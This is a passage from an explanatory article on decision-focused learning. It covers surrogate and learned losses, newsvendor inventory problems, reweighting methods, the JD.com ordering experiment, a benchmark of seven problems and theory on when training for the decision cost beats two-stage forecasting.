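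The best decision-trained network found 68% more correct pairs than the random forest, the next best method. But a one-layer network trained on decisions did no better on that task than choosing at random. The random forest matched the best network on the advertising task, where the artificial features contained almost all the information needed to reconstruct the true values.

The advertising forecasts themselves were poor. The one-layer decision-trained network had about 17 times the squared error of its accuracy-trained counterpart. The sum of its forecasts for a channel predicts how many customers the channel should reach. The true number was below 1 for most channels, but the network predicted at least 13 for every channel. Its predictions were still highly correlated with the true numbers (r² = 0.94), and the optimizer only needed forecasts that showed which channels were better than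 others. An advertiser who used the forecasts to decide whether a channel was worth its price would overpay.

Smoothing doesn't fully solve the problem of the flat loss. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları et al., 2025) gives an example with a single choice w between 0 and 1 and a true cost of 4w, so the best choice is 0. A forecast of −8 per unit makes the optimizer choose 1, for a regret of 4. Adding a penalty of 3w² makes the regret slope for forecasts between −6 and 0. At −8, however, the limit w ≤ 1 still binds and the gradient is zero, just as it was for the power plant at capacity. A larger penalty would widen the sloped region, but it would also move the smoothed choice further from the choice made without a penalty.

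Their remedy is to use a surrogate loss even when the optimizer is differentiable. One such loss is the regret plus the forecast cost of the best action minus the forecast cost of the chosen one. In the example this is 4 + 8 = 12, and it falls steadily as the forecast rises towards zero. On shortest-path, packing and facility-placement problems, training on this loss or on SPO+ consistently gave lower regret than training on the regret of the smoothed problem. With a fast approximate solver, training on the first loss came close to the regret of SPO+ on large shortest-path problems in a third of the time.

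### Learning the loss from samples

A differentiable layer needs a problem of a suitable form and access to its equations. *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses locally optimized decision losses (LODLs), which need only a solver that returns an answer. For each training case, the method adds random noise to the true values to create many possible forecasts, solves the problem with each, and records the regret. It then fits a simple convex loss to these results. The forecasting model trains on the fitted losses without calling the solver.

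For the two-route driver at x = 1, the variable route costs 2 and the fixed route 3. Sampled forecasts of 1, 1.5 and 2.5 have no regret, while 3.5 and 4 have a regret of 1. With separate weights for forecasts that are too high and too low, the best fit is about 0.3 times the squared error for forecasts above 2 and zero for those below. (In practice the program keeps every weight slightly above zero.) At x = 3, where the variable route costs 12, sampled forecasts between 10 and 14 all lead to the fixed route, so the fitted weight is close to zero and the cost of 12 would no longer tilt the line as it did under least squares. But because none of these samples is below 3, the fitted weight doesn't reflect the regret of 9 that such a forecast would cause.

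Shah and colleagues tried four kinds of loss. The simplest multiplies each squared error by a fitted weight. The quadratic loss also includes products of errors, so it can penalize errors that occur together. The "directed" version of each uses different weights for forecasts that are too high and too low. In the table, random forecasts score 0 and perfect forecasts score 1.

| Training loss | Cubic task | Web advertising | Stock portfolio |
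|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −0.95 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Differentiating through the optimizer | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| LODL, weighted | −0.93 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LODL, directed weighted | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| LODL, quadratic | −0.75 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| LODL, directed quadratic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

In the cubic task, a straight line has to forecast the values of 50 items, each worth 10x³ − 6.5x, and the optimizer picks the item with the highest forecast. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the least-squares line slopes slightly downwards, so the optimizer picks the item nearest −1, which has the lowest true value. This is why training on squared error does much worse than picking at random. The directed losses reverse the slope. On the portfolio task, where the cost is already smooth, differentiating through the optimizer worked best.

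The directed quadratic loss was the only one that did well throughout, and someone choosing a loss in advance might not know to pick it. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. In the advertising task, LODL was faster than differentiating through the optimizer only when the sampling ran on more than 20 processor cores, though several forecasting models can share the same fitted losses.

*Leaving the Nest* (Shah, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) identified two more fundamental problems with LODL. One is that the weights depend on the outcome. Suppose a resource would benefit person A by 0 or 1 with equal probability, and person B always by 0.55. B should get it, because A's average benefit is only 0.5. But the fitted loss gives about 1.5 times as much weight to the cases where A's benefit is 1, so the forecast for A that minimizes this loss is 0.602, and A gets the resource. The forecast is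 biased even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

The second problem is that a model's actual forecasts may be far from the true values. In a harder cubic task, the value is 10x³ − 7.5x, which has a peak inside the range as high as its right end. The sampled forecasts concentrate on this peak, but a linear model's forecasts can only be highest at one of the ends. LODL scored −0.67 on this task, even with 2,048 samples per case.

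Their replacement, efficient global losses (EGLs), makes the weights a function of the features, so cases with the same features get the same weight whatever the outcome. For the weighted loss, they prove that a sufficiently flexible model then forecasts the conditional mean, so A's forecast would be 0.5. EGL also takes its samples from partly trained forecasting models instead of adding noise to the true values. It scored 0.69 on the harder cubic task, the best possible for a straight line. In web advertising, it did about as well with 32 samples per case as LODL did with 2,048, and fitting the loss took 6% as long in total.

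Another approach, LANCER, fits a neural network to the decision loss and alternates between improving this network and improving the forecasting model. *Landscape Surrogate* (Zharmagambetov, Amos and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a stock portfolio problem, using a loss scale where perfect forecasts score 0 and random ones 1. LANCER scored 0.53, compared with 0.55 for LODL and 0.57 for two-stage training. Differentiating through the optimizer was slightly better, at 0.52.

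Learned losses did less well in later tests. In *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates*, Signorelli and Lombardi (2025) found that the results of LODL and EGL depended heavily on the kind of loss, and that LANCER often did worse than training for accuracy. SPO+ clearly beat all the learned losses where it applied. Their own method estimates both the regret and the uncertainty of that estimate, and calls the real solver when the uncertainty is too high. It needed nearly ten times fewer solver calls than the method it falls back on, usually with similar regret.

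Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025), in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, also call the solver only occasionally, but keep the multipliers from its solution. Between calls, the model trains on simple losses with targets adjusted by these multipliers. This approach matched or beat existing methods on two classes of problems, with much less training time.

Problems with many local minima are harder, because the gradient through the optimizer can point in an unhelpful direction. Kotary, Di Vito and colleagues, in *Learning Joint Models of Prediction and Optimization*, instead train a network to map features directly to an action, with built-in corrections or penalties to keep the action within the constraints. This leaves no forecast for a planner to read. Donti and colleagues' direct network had failed, but these networks succeeded on some problems where differentiating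 through the optimizer did not.

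## Stocking goods straight from data

Finding the best path on the grid only requires the average cost of each road segment, but the power-plant operator also needed to know how widely demand varied. The newsvendor problem is the simplest case where this variation matters. It is named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's copies in the morning, before knowing how many people will want one, and can't sell the leftovers the next day.

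### Why the mean is the wrong forecast

Suppose each unit costs c to order, and each sale lost for lack of stock costs p, where p is greater than c. If the shop orders q units and customers want D, its cost is

cq + p·max(D − q, 0)

To find the best order, consider adding one more unit to an order of q. The extra unit always costs c, and it saves p only if demand turns out to be higher than q. It is therefore worth ordering as long as

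p·P(D > q) > c

Let F(q) be the probability that demand is at most q, so that P(D > q) = 1 − F(q). The condition then becomes F(q) < (p − c)/p. The shop should keep adding units until F(q) reaches (p − c)/p. The order size at which this happens is the (p − c)/p quantile of demand.

For example, let c be 2 and p be 8, so that (p − c)/p is 0.75, and let demand be equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. F(7) is 0.7 and F(8) is 0.8, so the best order is 8. The eighth unit sells on 30% of days and saves 2.4 on average, more than the 2 it costs, while a ninth would save only 1.6. Ordering 8 costs 16 plus an average of 2.4 in lost sales, or 18.4 in total. Ordering the mean demand of 5.5 (assuming the shop can order half a unit) costs 11 plus an average of 10 in lost sales, or 21.

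An optimizer given a forecast of 5.5 treats it as certain, orders 5.5 and predicts a cost of 11. The true average cost is nearly twice that. The cost is nonlinear in demand and, as Liu points out, the average of a nonlinear cost generally differs from the cost at average demand.

This problem is easier to train on than shortest paths. The optimizer orders exactly the forecast amount, so every change in the forecast changes the order, and the loss has no flat regions. Beyond the unavoidable cost of meeting demand exactly, the shop pays 6 for every unit it is short and 2 for every unit left over. Statisticians use the same lopsided loss for quantile regression, which fits a model to a chosen quantile. Decision-focused learning therefore gives a forecast of 8 in this example, and no other forecast ties with it. This is the 75% quantile of demand, so labeling it "expected demand" would be misleading.

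### When no single number is enough

Liu also writes the newsvendor problem with the uncertainty in the constraints. The shop first orders q units and then, once it knows the demand D, sells x units, where x cannot exceed q or D. Replacing D with its mean gives a plan to sell 5.5 units every day, but fewer customers come on half of all days. In general, a plan that satisfies the constraints on average may violate them in many of the cases that occur.

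Duality does not solve this problem. Every linear program has a dual, in which the limits in the constraints become coefficients in the objective. Uncertain demand then becomes an uncertain coefficient, and its mean would be enough if the same dual solution were best for every level of demand. But the best solution depends on the demand that actually occurs, so averaging the demand first still gives the wrong answer.

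The mean can also fail when only prices are uncertain, if the buyer can wait to see them. Suppose two suppliers each charge 1 or 5 with equal probability, independently. Both have a mean price of 3, but a buyer who chooses after seeing the prices pays 2 on average. Someone deciding in advance whether to enter the business would need to know the spread of prices.

With one product, a single number still works if it is the right quantile, but with several products there may be no such number. *Decision-Focused Bias Correction for Fluid Approximation* (Er and Liu, 2025) gives an example with two types of customer and three types of resource, which could describe a call centre serving two languages. A pair of agents, one for each language, costs 9, and an agent who speaks both costs 6. Each day three people call, either all in the first language or all in the second, with equal probability. An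 unanswered call costs 30 in the first language and 32 in the second.

The best plan is to hire three bilingual agents for 18. Covering both possibilities with single-language agents would take three for each language and cost 27. But no forecast of the two call numbers leads the optimizer to hire a bilingual agent. If the forecast is three calls in the first language and none in the second, the optimizer hires three agents for the first. If the forecast is the mean, 1.5 calls in each language, it hires 1.5 agents for each, which leaves half of the calls unanswered and costs 60 on average. Bilingual agents are only worth their higher wage when the manager doesn't know which language callers will speak, and with any single forecast the optimizer plans as if this were known.

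Er and Liu derive exact conditions for when a suitable forecast exists. For example, if the network splits into separate problems with one customer type and one resource each, a quantile of demand is a suitable forecast for each problem. Such a forecast can be worth finding because it takes less data to learn than a full distribution of demand. In one of their experiments, a method using demand scenarios needed about 20 times as much training data to reach the same cost.

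### Reweighting past demand

In the call-centre example, the optimizer would choose the bilingual agents if the forecast listed both possibilities with a probability of one half each. Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, showed how to make such lists from past data. "Prescriptive" here means that the method goes from today's circumstances to an action, where predictive analytics would stop at a forecast. It has three steps:

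1. Give each past day i a weight aᵢ(x) according to how similar its features were to today's features x. The weights add up to 1.
2. For each possible action, work out what it would have cost on each past day, and take the weighted average of these costs.
3. Choose the action with the lowest average.

For the newsvendor, this means choosing the q that minimizes

Σ aᵢ(x)·[cq + p·max(Dᵢ − q, 0)]

where Dᵢ is the demand on past day i. Suppose the five past days most like today had demands of 3, 4, 4, 6 and 9, and each gets a weight of 0.2. The weights of the days with a demand of 6 or less add up to 0.8, the first total to reach 0.75, so the shop should order 6. The mean of these demands is 5.2.

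The simplest method gives equal weight to the few past days whose features are nearest to today's. Kernel methods give a day less weight the further its features are from today's. A decision tree gives equal weight to all past days it puts in the same group as today, and a random forest averages these weights over many trees. Standard software grows the trees for predictive accuracy, so this is still two-stage training, but the forecast is a whole distribution.

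Bertsimas and Kallus proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the cost with nearest-neighbour and kernel weights approaches the lowest that the features allow as the data grow. They had no such proof for trees and forests, although the forest did best overall in their simulations. One simulation involved shipping goods from five warehouses to twelve destinations. With fewer than about 64 past cases, ignoring the features beat most of the other methods, probably because there were too few similar days to learn from. With more data, reweighting approached the best possible cost, while optimizing against a single forecast for each destination stopped improving well short of it.

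Trees grown for accuracy can miss distinctions that matter for ordering stock. Suppose a shop near a stadium always sells 5 units on ordinary days, but on match days, which are half of all days, it sells either 2 or 8 with equal probability. Mean demand is 5 on both kinds of day, so splitting the data by match day doesn't reduce the squared error, and the accuracy criterion gives no reason to make that split. With the same costs as before, a shop that treats all days alike has an average cost of at least 16 a day, while ordering 5 on ordinary days and 8 on match days lowers it to 13.

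A program that chooses a tree's questions by decision cost would find this split. For each possible question, it works out the best order for each of the two resulting groups, then keeps the question with the lowest total cost. Bertsimas and Kallus considered this approach but thought it too slow for most problems, because it requires solving an optimization problem for every possible split. They made an exception for simple cases such as the newsvendor, where a formula gives the best order. Elmachtoub, Liang and McNellis later built trees this way for shortest-path problems.

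### Measuring what the features are worth

Bertsimas and Kallus also introduced the coefficient of prescriptiveness, P, which measures how much a method gains from the features:

P = 1 − (cost of the method − cost with perfect foresight) / (cost without features − cost with perfect foresight)

The numerator is the method's average regret, and the denominator is the regret of the best fixed action chosen from past outcomes alone. P is 1 for perfect foresight, 0 for a method that does only as well as ignoring the features, and negative for one that does worse. It resembles R², the share of variance a forecast explains, but measures costs.

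Suppose the demand of 1 to 10 comes from two equally common kinds of day. On wet days, demand is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5, and on dry days anything from 6 to 10.

| Order | Wet days | Dry days | Average cost | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, ignoring the weather | 5.5 | 5.5 | 21.0 | −0.35 |
| 75% quantile, ignoring the weather | 8 | 8 | 18.4 | 0 |
| Mean for that weather | 3 | 8 | 15.8 | 0.35 |
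| 75% quantile for that weather | 4 | 9 | 14.6 | 0.51 |
| Actual demand (perfect foresight) | 1 to 5 | 6 to 10 | 11.0 | 1 |

No method can score above 0.51 here, because the weather doesn't fully determine demand. A low P can therefore mean either that the method is poor or that the features carry little information. *Robust Data-driven Prescriptiveness Optimization* (2023) notes that researchers had used P only to compare methods, and proposes optimizing a cautious version of it directly.

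Bertsimas and Kallus tested reweighting on data from a media company that supplies DVDs and similar goods to about 50,000 shops. Shelf space is the main constraint, so each week the company decides how much of each shop's space to give to each title. (A health ministry dividing a limited stock of medicine among clinics, as in Sierra Leone, has much the same problem.) New releases sell the most but are the hardest to predict. They combined four years of sales records with film ratings, box-office takings and local search-engine traffic, and used a random forest to weight past sales.

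They then replayed 150 weeks, from December 2011 to November 2014, using only earlier data for each week's decision. Averaged over almost 20,000 shops, P was 0.88. The baseline was stronger than usual because it accounted for how long each title had been on sale. At four shops they examined more closely, P was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.40 to 0.57 for filling the shelves in proportion to the same forest's sales forecasts. The gap therefore comes from how the two methods use the forest. The single forecasts still usually did better than the baseline, as they do in the table.

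An important limitation is that the figure of 0.88 comes from a replay of past weeks, when the company was not using the method, and assumes every shop had only a quarter of its real capacity. The company's data recorded sales, and when a title sells out, sales give only a lower limit on demand. Bertsimas and Kallus corrected for this when choosing orders by shifting the weight of sold-out weeks onto weeks with higher sales. But scoring the orders also requires the true demand, so they reduced the shops' capacity in the replay, which made orders so small that unrecorded demand hardly ever affected the score.

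### Learning the order directly

Another approach skips the demand forecast and learns a formula for the order itself. *A survey of contextual optimization methods for decision making under uncertainty* (Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues, 2023) calls this decision rule optimization. It credits *The Big Data Newsvendor* (Ban and Rudin, 2019) with bringing the approach to operations research, although reinforcement learning already used a similar idea.

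Ban and Rudin's rule sets the order to a constant plus a multiple of each feature. They use a linear program to find the rule of this form that would have given the lowest average newsvendor cost on past days. In the weather example, with x equal to 0 on wet days and 1 on dry days, the best rule is to order 4 + 5x. If there are many features, they add a penalty for large multiples so that the rule doesn't fit noise. They also prove that leaving out a relevant feature causes errors that no amount of data can fix. A shop that ignores the weather will order 8 every day, which is too much on wet days and too little on dry ones.

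They tested this rule on nurse staffing in the emergency room of a large British teaching hospital. They also tested a second method, which weights past demands by similarity, much as Bertsimas and Kallus do. The benchmark set staffing from past demand on the same day of the week. On data not used for fitting, the best direct rule cost 23% less than the benchmark, saving £44,219 a year, and the best weighting method cost 24% less, saving £46,555. Both savings were statistically significant, but they were calculated from past records, so they don't show what would happen if the hospital followed the rule.

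The two methods did almost equally well, but the weighting method was about a thousand times faster, taking 0.05 seconds to find a staffing level. It also gives a distribution of demand that managers can inspect.

Direct rules have problems too. *Applying Deep Learning to the Newsvendor Problem* (2016) criticizes the linear rule for working poorly when there are far more features than past cases, or few cases for each combination of features, and proposes a neural network instead. Bertsimas and Kallus raise the more basic objection that many problems have constraints that a simple formula for the action won't respect. For example, a separate linear rule for each DVD title would not keep the total within the shelf space. Donti and colleagues' direct network also broke its constraints, in this case the ramp limits.

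### An experiment at JD.com

The Chinese online retailer JD.com has a harder version of the problem, because it orders repeatedly and doesn't know how long each delivery will take. In *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, Qi, Shi and colleagues trained a neural network to output the size of each order directly.

Qi and colleagues first worked out what each past order should have been, given the demand and delivery times that followed. The formula for this ideal order is similar to the newsvendor's. If running short costs three times as much as holding stock, and the next delivery comes ten days after this one, the stock on arrival should cover demand for the first eight of those days. The ideal order is that amount minus the stock already there when it arrives. They then trained the network to match these orders as closely as possible.

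Training on ideal orders differs from training on cost, and the result depends on how one measures closeness to the ideal order. In the single-day newsvendor problem, the ideal order in hindsight is the demand, so training on the squared distance from it would give the mean, 5.5, at a cost of 21. More generally, Liu notes that the guarantees for such networks depend heavily on how well the training loss matches the decision loss.

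In a test on past data for 24,333 food products, the network's orders cost 23% more than the ideal ones. Two other methods used the same kinds of network to forecast demand and delivery times, then calculated an order from the forecasts. Their orders cost 36% and 37.5% more than the ideal, so the direct network's orders cost about 9% less than those of the better alternative. Both alternatives used a single forecast for the delivery time, because working with the full distribution of demand and delivery times would have taken too much computation.

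The field experiment ran for 30 days from 30 March 2020. The network placed the orders for 6,097 combinations of product and warehouse, covering goods such as tea sets, baking supplies and seasonings. JD.com's existing system, which forecasts first and then calculates an order, handled the rest. The company's marketing and retail teams volunteered the products, so the assignment was not random. The researchers then picked an equal number of comparison cases with similar demand and delivery times.

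| Average per product and warehouse | Network | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding cost | 598 | 810 | −26.1% |
| Cost of running out | 496 | 1,028 | −51.7% |
| Total cost | 1,095 | 1,837 | −40.4% |
| Share of days out of stock | 17% | 26% | −34.6% |

Reductions in both holding costs and shortages are a good sign, because ordering more would have reduced shortages but raised holding costs. Qi and colleagues also compared how the two groups had changed since before the experiment, to check that the gap between them didn't already exist. Still, matching can only remove differences that the researchers measured, and the teams may have volunteered products for reasons that affected the results.

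It is also unclear how much of the 40% came from predicting orders directly. The existing system differed from the network in other ways, such as its forecasting models. In the test on past data, where the alternatives used similar networks, the advantage was only 9%. The experiment is good evidence that the new system worked better than the old one but weaker evidence that forecasting demand first was the old system's main problem.

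### What a user can still inspect

All of these methods produce a policy in the broad sense that they turn features into orders, but they differ in what else they give their users.

| Method | What the user sees | What the user can check | If costs change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted past demand | Past demands with their weights | Whether the whole distribution matches later demand | Optimize again |
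| Direct rule for one product | An order that is also a quantile | Whether demand stays within it as often as it should | Train again |
| JD.com's network | An order, with separate forecasts of demand and delivery time | Whether the forecasts look reasonable | Train again |
| Network with only an order as output | An order | What the orders end up costing | Train again |

The last column matters when prices change. If the shop's ordering cost rises from 2 to 5, the right quantile falls from 75% to 37.5%. A shop that has the distribution for each kind of weather can immediately switch to ordering 2 on wet days and 7 on dry days, for an average cost of 32.1, while a shop that has only the rule 4 + 5x and keeps using it pays 34.1.

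With a single product and known costs, a direct rule's order is also a prediction about demand. An order of 4 on a wet day means that demand should be 4 or less on at least three wet days out of four. Anyone can check this against sales records, as long as the shop also records the customers it turns away. The order is misleading only if someone mistakes it for expected demand, which is 1 lower.

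Reading an order as a quantile of demand gets harder once products share a constraint. For the DVD distributor, the best order for every title in a shop is the same quantile of that title's demand, but which quantile depends on how scarce shelf space is that week. An order of 20 could be the 60% quantile in one shop and the 90% quantile in another, and the quantile can't be identified from the order size alone. In the call centre, a decision to staff three bilingual agents doesn't correspond to any forecast of calls.

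JD.com's network is a partial exception among the direct methods, because it also forecasts demand and delivery times. Qi and colleagues included these forecasts in the training loss with a small weight, partly to speed up learning and partly to help staff investigate unusual orders. A strange demand forecast can warn staff of a problem, but the network doesn't calculate its order from the forecasts by a fixed formula, so the order can be wrong even when the forecasts look sensible.

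## When decision training helps, on a benchmark of seven problems

Most comparisons so far come from researchers who tested their own method on problems they chose. Mandi and colleagues instead compared ordinary two-stage training with ten decision-focused methods on seven public problems, using the same tuning procedure throughout.

### The problems and the score

| Problem | What the model forecasts | Action | Model |
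|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Simulated costs of 40 road segments | A path across the five-by-five grid | Linear |
| Portfolio | Simulated asset returns | How much of each asset to hold, with a cap on risk | Linear |
| Warcraft maps | Cost of crossing each square, from an image of a video-game map | A path from corner to corner | Convolutional neural network |
| Scheduling | Half-hourly Irish electricity prices | When to run jobs on three machines | Linear |
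| Knapsack | Values of 48 half-hour slots, based on the same prices | Which slots to book within a capacity | Linear |
| Matching | Whether one scientific paper cites another | Pairs of papers, with quotas for pairs within and across fields | Neural network with one hidden layer |
| Subset selection | Simulated scores of 25, 50 or 100 items | The top fifth of the items | Linear |

The usual score is relative regret, which is the regret in each test case divided by the cost of the best action, averaged over all cases. (Elmachtoub and Grigas divided total regret by total cost, which gives more weight to cases with higher costs.) For the portfolios, Mandi and colleagues use plain regret, because in some cases every asset loses money, so the best choice is to hold nothing and the divisor is zero. For subset selection, the data contain only the best selections and not the scores behind them, so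 they measure the share of items that a method misses. Two-stage training has no scores to fit in that problem, so it can be compared with the other methods on only six problems.

Each method was tested with a range of settings, and the combination with the lowest regret on a separate set of cases was then run ten times from different random starting points. Even the two-stage models benefited slightly from information about decisions, because regret determined their learning rate. But there were only eight possible settings for two-stage training, compared with 576 combinations for one of the other methods.

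### Which methods led

Three of the methods, SPO+, PFYL and DBB, were used in the grid experiments. I-MLE also adds random noise to the forecasts. QPTL and HSD differentiate through a relaxed problem that allows fractional choices. MAP and three ranking losses train the forecasts to put the best action ahead of others in a stored list.

| Problem | How two-stage training did | Leading methods |
|---|---|---|
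| Grid, degree 1 | Best | Two-stage, then SPO+ |
| Grid, degree 2 | Joint best | Two-stage and SPO+ |
| Grid, degrees 4 to 8 | Behind the leaders | I-MLE at degree 4, PFYL at 6 and 8 |
| Portfolio | Close to the best, and ahead of four methods | SPO+, with MAP and all three ranking losses ahead of it at the highest degree |
| Warcraft maps | Worst by a wide margin | SPO+, MAP and a ranking loss on most map sizes |
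| Scheduling | Ahead of two ranking losses | SPO+, PFYL, I-MLE, MAP and the third ranking loss |
| Knapsack | Behind five or six methods | QPTL at the smallest capacity, DBB at the other two |
| Matching | Similar to most methods in two of three versions | I-MLE and QPTL in those two versions |

No method was best on every problem. SPO+ was the most dependable, since it was rarely far from the best, and Mandi and colleagues suggest MAP for large problems because it is faster and usually has similar regret. How well the other methods did depended on the problem. QPTL did well on the knapsack problem, where allowing fractions of a slot barely changes the solution, but badly on scheduling, where allowing fractions probably changes it a lot. On the portfolio problem, QPTL, DBB, I-MLE and PFYL all had higher regret than two-stage training. These four methods were designed for linear constraints,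 and the portfolio problem's cap on risk is quadratic. On the matching problem, even the best method had a relative regret above 80%.

Decision-focused learning had its clearest advantage on the Warcraft maps. All the decision-focused methods that Mandi and colleagues could run had much lower regret than two-stage training, and the gap grew as the maps went from 12 to 30 squares across. The researchers suggest this is because a larger map has more squares where a forecast error of a given size can divert the path.

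Decision-focused learning also took far longer than two-stage training. On the scheduling problem, a pass through the data took almost 100 times as long with SPO+, DBB, I-MLE or PFYL. MAP and the ranking losses fell in between, because they called the solver only 5% of the time and otherwise reused stored solutions.

Newer work has mostly improved speed and scale. The solver-free losses LAVA and WISE remove much of the extra training time on linear problems. *Scaling Decision-Focused Learning to Large Problems with Lagrangian Decomposition* (Eilles-Chan Way, Percot and colleagues, 2026) splits a large problem into smaller ones that computers can solve in parallel, and tests this on portfolios and on knapsack problems with several capacity limits. On problems with up to eight times as many variables as is typical in related work, this approach consistently beat standard decision-focused methods.

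The benchmark is also limited to models that train once, on a fixed set of data. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) covers models that update after each decision. In simulations, its methods beat online versions of both two-stage training and smart predict-then-optimize, whether or not conditions changed over time.

### Three ways to learn from the same data

On the grid, two-stage training was best when the linear model was correct and fell behind as the model became more wrong. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, proved a general version of this pattern for problems with nonlinear costs. They compared three ways to get from n past observations to an action:

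- Estimate-then-optimize fits a family of probability distributions by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. It then picks the action with the lowest expected cost under the fitted distribution. This is two-stage training.
- Integrated estimation-optimization works out which action each parameter value leads to and what that action would have cost on the past data. It keeps the parameter value with the lowest cost. This is decision-focused learning.
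- Sample average approximation uses no model, and picks the action that would have had the lowest average cost on the past data.

For example, suppose a shop loses 5 for every unit it is short and 1 for every unit left over. Its best order is the 5/6 quantile of demand. Suppose also that demand is normally distributed with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The best order is then the mean plus 0.97.

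With two-stage training, the shop averages its past demands and adds 0.97 to set its order. With decision-focused learning, it looks for the mean whose order would have cost the least on past days, and that order is the 5/6 quantile of the past demands. Sample average approximation gives the same order, because with one product every possible order corresponds to some mean.

The average is the more precise of the two estimates. By standard large-sample formulas, the shop's expected regret is about 0.75/n with two-stage training and 1.67/n with the other two methods, so those methods need about 2.2 times as much data to do equally well. They need more because the decision loss discards information. It pushes the order up equally whether demand was just above the order or far above it, so only the number of days on each side matters, while the average also uses the distances. Liu argues that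 decision-focused learning in general filters out much of what the data contain by turning forecasts into actions and costs, which helps when the model is misspecified but slows learning when it is correct.

Decision-focused learning and sample average approximation differ when one parameter affects several decisions. In one experiment, Elmachtoub and colleagues used five products whose mean demands were all multiples of the same unknown number. Decision-focused learning can estimate that number from the data on all five products, while sample average approximation sets each order separately.

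Regret depends on which days happen to be in the data, so it has a probability distribution. The main theorem is that if the model family contains the true distribution and there is enough data, two-stage training is the least likely of the three methods to exceed any given level of regret, and sample average approximation is the most likely. This property, called first-order stochastic dominance, is stronger than having the lowest average regret.

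The proof starts from the fact that regret near the best action grows with the square of the error in the parameters, so a more precise estimate gives lower regret. Maximum likelihood is the most precise method in large samples, by the Cramér–Rao bound. Decision-focused learning beats sample average approximation because it considers only actions that the correct model could produce.

If the model family is misspecified, the order reverses. With unlimited data, sample average approximation finds the best action, because it doesn't use the model. Decision-focused learning finds the best action that any parameter value can produce. Two-stage training finds the optimal action for the best-fitting distribution. That action is never better than the one decision-focused learning finds, and it is often worse.

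When the action also depends on features, the theorem covers only the first two methods. It excludes sample average approximation because, without a model, that method could select the perfect action for every past day but give no guidance for the next day.

### Slightly wrong models

Nearly every real model is somewhat wrong, but the theorem's reversal in favour of decision-focused learning assumes unlimited data. Suppose the true standard deviation of the shop's demand is 1.2, while the shop still assumes 1. With two-stage training, its order will be about 0.19 too low on average, however much data it collects. The table gives the approximate expected regret, using the same large-sample formulas.

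| Days of data | Correct model, two-stage | Correct model, decision-focused | Wrong model, two-stage | Wrong model, decision-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.167 | 0.128 | 0.200 |
| 40 | 0.019 | 0.042 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| 200 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

With the wrong model, two-stage training is better with 10 days of data, the two methods are about equal at 40, and decision-focused learning is clearly better at 200.

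In the earlier theorem, the ranking of the two methods flips as soon as the model is wrong at all, so Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) studied this transition in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*. They split regret into a part that never shrinks, a part that shrinks like 1/√n and a part that shrinks like 1/n. Decision-focused learning does at least as well on the first two parts, whatever the model. In the shop, its permanent part is zero, compared with about 0.025 for two-stage training. Two-stage training can do better only on the third part, and does when the model is correct or nearly correct. In the shop, the third part is about 1.0/n for two-stage training and 2.0/n for decision-focused learning. This part therefore matters most when there is little data and the model is only slightly wrong.

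*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the size of the misspecification with the size of the random error in the estimates. If the misspecification is much smaller, two-stage training is best and sample average approximation worst. If it is much larger, the ranking reverses. If the two are similar, the best method depends on the problem. In that case two-stage training has the most bias and the least variance, sample average approximation has the least bias and the most variance, and decision-focused learning falls between them on both. The shop is in this situation at 40 days, because the average of its past demands typically misses the true mean by 0.19 and the wrong standard deviation lowers the order by the same amount.

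Lan and colleagues also show that some kinds of misspecification hardly matter. For example, if the shop's model has the wrong shape for very low demand, two-stage training will still lead to the right order as long as the true 5/6 quantile is 0.97 above the mean.

All these results assume that expected cost changes smoothly with the action and that a single parameter value is best. The first condition can hold for ordering stock but not for choosing a path, because the answer jumps from one path to another.

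### Linear problems and near-ties

Hu and colleagues studied linear problems, where these jumps occur. In their simplest example, the action is a number between −1 and 1, and its cost is the action multiplied by a random amount whose average is x. The best action is therefore 1 when x is negative and −1 when x is positive. The model is built so that its prediction of this average rises in step with x, but it has to estimate where the average crosses zero.

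If the estimate is wrong by θ, the model chooses the wrong action only when x is between 0 and θ, where little is at stake, so the expected regret is θ²/2. With least squares, the variance of the estimate is σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance, so the expected regret is σ²/(2n), and ten times as much data cuts it to a tenth. When Hu and colleagues trained the same model directly on decision cost in simulations, regret shrank more slowly, roughly as n^(−2/3), so ten times as much data cut it by a factor of only about 4.6. One reason is that the decision loss is the same for all crossing points between two neighbouring values of x in the data.

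Their general result depends on how often the two best actions are nearly tied. Take the gap in expected cost between the best corner and the next best one, and suppose that the probability of a gap smaller than δ is at most proportional to δ^α. If α is 0, near-ties can be as common as you like, and a larger α makes them rarer. If the model family is correct, regret then shrinks at these rates, ignoring logarithmic factors:

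Two-stage training: n^(−(1+α)/2)

Decision-focused learning: n^(−(1+α)/(2+α))

A forecast error of size ε can change the action only if the gap is smaller than roughly ε, which happens with probability about ε^α. The wrong action then adds about ε of regret, so the expected regret is about ε^(1+α). For a correct model with a fixed number of parameters, ε shrinks like n^(−1/2), which gives the first rate.

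When α is 0, both rates are n^(−1/2), so earlier theory that allowed for any number of near-ties showed no difference between the methods. When α is 1, the rates are n^(−1) and n^(−2/3), as in the example.

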